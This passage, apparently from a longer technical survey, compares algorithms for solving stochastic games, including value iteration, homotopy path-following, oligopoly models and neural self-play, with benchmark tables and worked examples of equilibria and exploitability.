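Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*, added this version of value iteration to PRISM-games, along with strategy iteration and quadratic programming. A quadratic program minimises a function that may contain products of two unknowns. If Max can move from a state of value v to states of value v₁ or v₂, the program requires v to be at least v₁ and at least v₂, and adds (v − v₁)(v − v₂) to the function. This product is zero only if v equals the larger of v₁ and v₂.

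The experiments covered 34 models with up to 480,464 states, some from real applications and some built to be difficult, with a limit of 15 minutes for each. The table gives times in seconds for the faster of two variants of each algorithm.

| Model | States | Value iteration | Strategy iteration | Quadratic or higher-order program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid, easy property | 480,464 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
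| Robot on a grid, hard property | 480,464 | over 900 | 825 | over 900 |
| Two investors | 172,240 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
| Cloud computing | 34,954 | 2 | under 1 | 21 |
| One loop of 20,001 states | 20,003 | 226 | over 900 | over 900 |
| 1,000 loops of three states | 3,002 | 151 | 3 | 4 |
| Chain with a very unlikely path to the target | 61 | over 900 | over 900 | under 1 |

Value iteration and strategy iteration performed about equally well overall, and most of their variants solved 26 to 31 models. The best versions of quadratic programming solved about 25. The original version solved only three, because it first uses Condon's method to turn the game into a stopping game. This conversion adds small chances of losing, which are already too small for ordinary computer arithmetic in a game with 27 states.

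The structure of the graph mattered more than its size. Strategy iteration failed on the 61-state chain only because PRISM-games evaluates a fixed pair of strategies by value iteration. Value iteration with the old stopping rule finished more models than the safe version, but three of its answers were wrong by more than 0.1.

For zero-sum games with simultaneous moves, PRISM-games uses value iteration with Shapley's operator. If two players have different goals, it searches each state for the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Over a fixed number of steps, this is backward induction. Over an infinite horizon, it is value iteration with the same selection rule, and it may not converge.

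### Following a path of equilibria

A homotopy method starts with an easy problem, gradually deforms it into the real one, and tracks the solution along the way. *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Herings and Peeters, 2000) uses this idea in the first algorithm that finds a stationary equilibrium of almost every discounted general-sum game.

The user chooses a prior, which is a guess at every player's stationary strategy. At each step, each player believes that the others follow the prior with probability 1 − t and their current strategies with probability t. When t = 0, each player faces an MDP. When t = 1, the beliefs are correct and the strategies form an equilibrium of the original game.

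In the common-interest version of the example game, Top or Left is a player's best choice if they expect their partner to make the matching choice with probability above about 0.438. If the prior sets this probability at 1/2, the players start with Top and Left, and raising t only makes them more confident. The path ends at Top/Left, where each player gets 2. If the prior is 0.4, the path ends at Bottom/Right, where each gets 1.

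The equilibrium conditions have one more unknown than equations because t is unknown, so their solutions form curves, except in rare degenerate games. These curves are bounded because probabilities and values are bounded, and they can end only at t = 0 or t = 1. There is only one solution at t = 0, so the curve that starts there cannot return to t = 0 and must end at t = 1.

Separate curves join all other equilibria at t = 1 in pairs, so almost every game has an odd number of stationary equilibria. The common-interest game has three. With a prior of 1/2, the curve from Bottom/Right runs back to t ≈ 0.12, turns around, and ends at the third equilibrium, in which both players randomise.

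This is the same parity argument as in the End-of-Line problem, and the path can be just as long. The path consists of pieces, each with a fixed set of actions in use. With two players, five states and five actions, there are 31¹⁰ such sets, or about 8 × 10¹⁴. This count does not prove that any path is long, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel showed in 2006 that a related path-following method can take exponentially many steps even on one-shot games. Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Savani later proved that finding the equilibrium at the end of the path is PSPACE-complete for one-shot games, which probably makes it much harder than finding just any equilibrium.

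The paths are short on random games. *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Dang, Herings and Li, 2022) reports that the Herings–Peeters method took at most about 10,000 steps on average on games of this size.

#### Smoother paths and measured times

The original path has a kink wherever a player starts or stops using an action. Newer methods avoid kinks by adding a penalty that keeps every probability above zero. In *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues add (1 − t)η Σ log x(a) to a player's payoff in each state, where x(a) is the probability of action a and η sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, the player chooses the worse one with probability 0.09 when (1 − t)η = 0.1 and 0.01 when (1 − t)η = 0.01. The penalty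 disappears at t = 1. With suitable weights on the logarithms, the method converges for every finite discounted game, including degenerate ones.

The free program sGameSolver offers this method and another based on quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The second method starts with completely random choices and gradually makes the players more likely to choose better actions. The table gives average times for the logarithmic method on random games. A dash means no time was reported.

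| States | Actions per player | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| 20 | 8 | 4 s | 47 s | 6 min | 51 min |
| 50 | 4 | 10 s | 2 min | 13 min | 58 min |
| 200 | 2 | 34 s | 7 min | 53 min | 6 h 40 min |
| 800 | 2 | 49 min | – | – | – |

Fewer than 1% of runs failed with the default settings. Extra players add a lot of computation, since five players with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions per state. Extra states do too: for two players with two actions each, doubling the states from 200 to 400, or from 400 to 800, made the computation take nine to ten times as long.

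Dang and colleagues also use a logarithmic penalty, and their path-following method took 7% to 30% as long as the Herings–Peeters method. They compared it with PATH, a general-purpose solver for equations and inequalities of this type. PATH was usually faster when it found a solution, but it solved only nine out of ten random games with two players and four out of ten with five, while their method solved them all.

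### Dynamic oligopoly

Economists use stochastic games to model industries in which a few firms invest, enter and leave. A firm's state might be the quality of its product, and its profit depends on the states of all the firms. With six firms and 20 quality levels, an industry has 64 million joint states. If the firms are interchangeable, only 177,100 of these are distinct, but still far more than the homotopy methods above can handle.

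Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire introduced the usual method in the 1990s. In each round, the method goes through all the states and finds each firm's best investment, given the rivals' strategies and the estimated values from the previous round. It then updates the firm's strategy and value, and repeats the process until the strategies and values barely change. Pakes and McGuire later proposed a version that simulates the industry and updates only the states it visits, much as Q-learning does.

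Neither version is guaranteed to converge, for the same reasons that value iteration can fail in general-sum games. If the full method converges, the user can check the result by solving one MDP per firm.

A bigger problem is that the method may find one equilibrium without indicating that others exist. It also cannot find some equilibria. In the common-interest game, a player who expects the matching choice with probability 0.45 always chooses Top or Left, and one who expects it with probability 0.43 never does. Repeated best responses therefore move away from the equilibrium at 0.438, however close to it they start. In 2010 David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues found many equilibria that the method cannot reach in a model of firms whose costs fall with experience.

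A stochastic game can have several equilibria, so an economist who reports how a policy would affect an industry may be describing only one of several possible outcomes. *A User’s Guide to Solving Dynamic Stochastic Games Using the Homotopy Method* recommends homotopy especially for such games. The economist can vary a parameter of the model itself, such as how quickly firms forget what they have learned, instead of starting from an artificial game, and follow the path of equilibria as the parameter changes. If the path bends back, it passes through several equilibria for the same parameter value. The method can still miss equilibria that lie on separate paths.

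### Self-play with neural networks

When a game has too many states to list, a neural network can take a description of the current state as input and output a probability for each action. In self-play, copies of the network play each other, and training makes actions that led to better results more likely. Simple self-play can cycle through strategies without converging, as in matching pennies. Common remedies are to train against an average of past strategies, or to limit each update and reward the network for randomising.

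The most careful recent comparison of these approaches concerns a different model, games with imperfect information, in which players do not see the whole state. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested seven algorithms on a version of Liar's Dice and on two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex with hidden moves. They scored each trained network by its exploitability,

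½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ],

where J is player 1's expected payoff and π₁ and π₂ are the network's strategies in the two roles. This is what a perfect opponent would win on average when playing each role half the time. It is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Over 7,000 training runs, general-purpose policy gradient methods did at least as well as the specialised algorithms from game theory, and usually better. These methods limit the size of each update and reward randomising. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only a few of the many specialised algorithms, and that each run stopped after 10 million steps, when the networks were probably still improving. The results are therefore weak evidence about stochastic games in which everyone sees the state.

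#### Measuring exploitability

In a stochastic game with a manageable number of states, exploitability is easy to compute by solving one MDP per player. Hidden information makes this harder. The games in the comparison have up to about 29 billion states, and Rudolph and colleagues needed specially written programs to compute exploitability exactly, which took 30 to 90 seconds. Earlier studies typically used games 100,000 times smaller, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026). *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for one of the Hex variants, 3 × 3 was the largest board on which the exact calculation was practical.

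For larger games, researchers freeze the trained network and train a new opponent to beat it, as Littman did in the soccer experiment. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, which is defined by the best possible opponent, and training may not find that opponent.

Suppose a network for rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins 1/4 per round on average. If the opponent's training stopped early and it plays paper only half the time and rock otherwise, it wins 1/8. Testing the network against this weaker opponent therefore shows only half of what the network can lose per round.

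The error can be much larger if a strategy loses only to one sequence of 30 moves, like the password in the earlier example, because an opponent trained for a few million games will almost certainly miss the flaw. A high measured exploitability proves that a strategy is weak, but a low one may only mean that the opponent was poorly trained. Matches between trained networks can't replace this test, since network A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.
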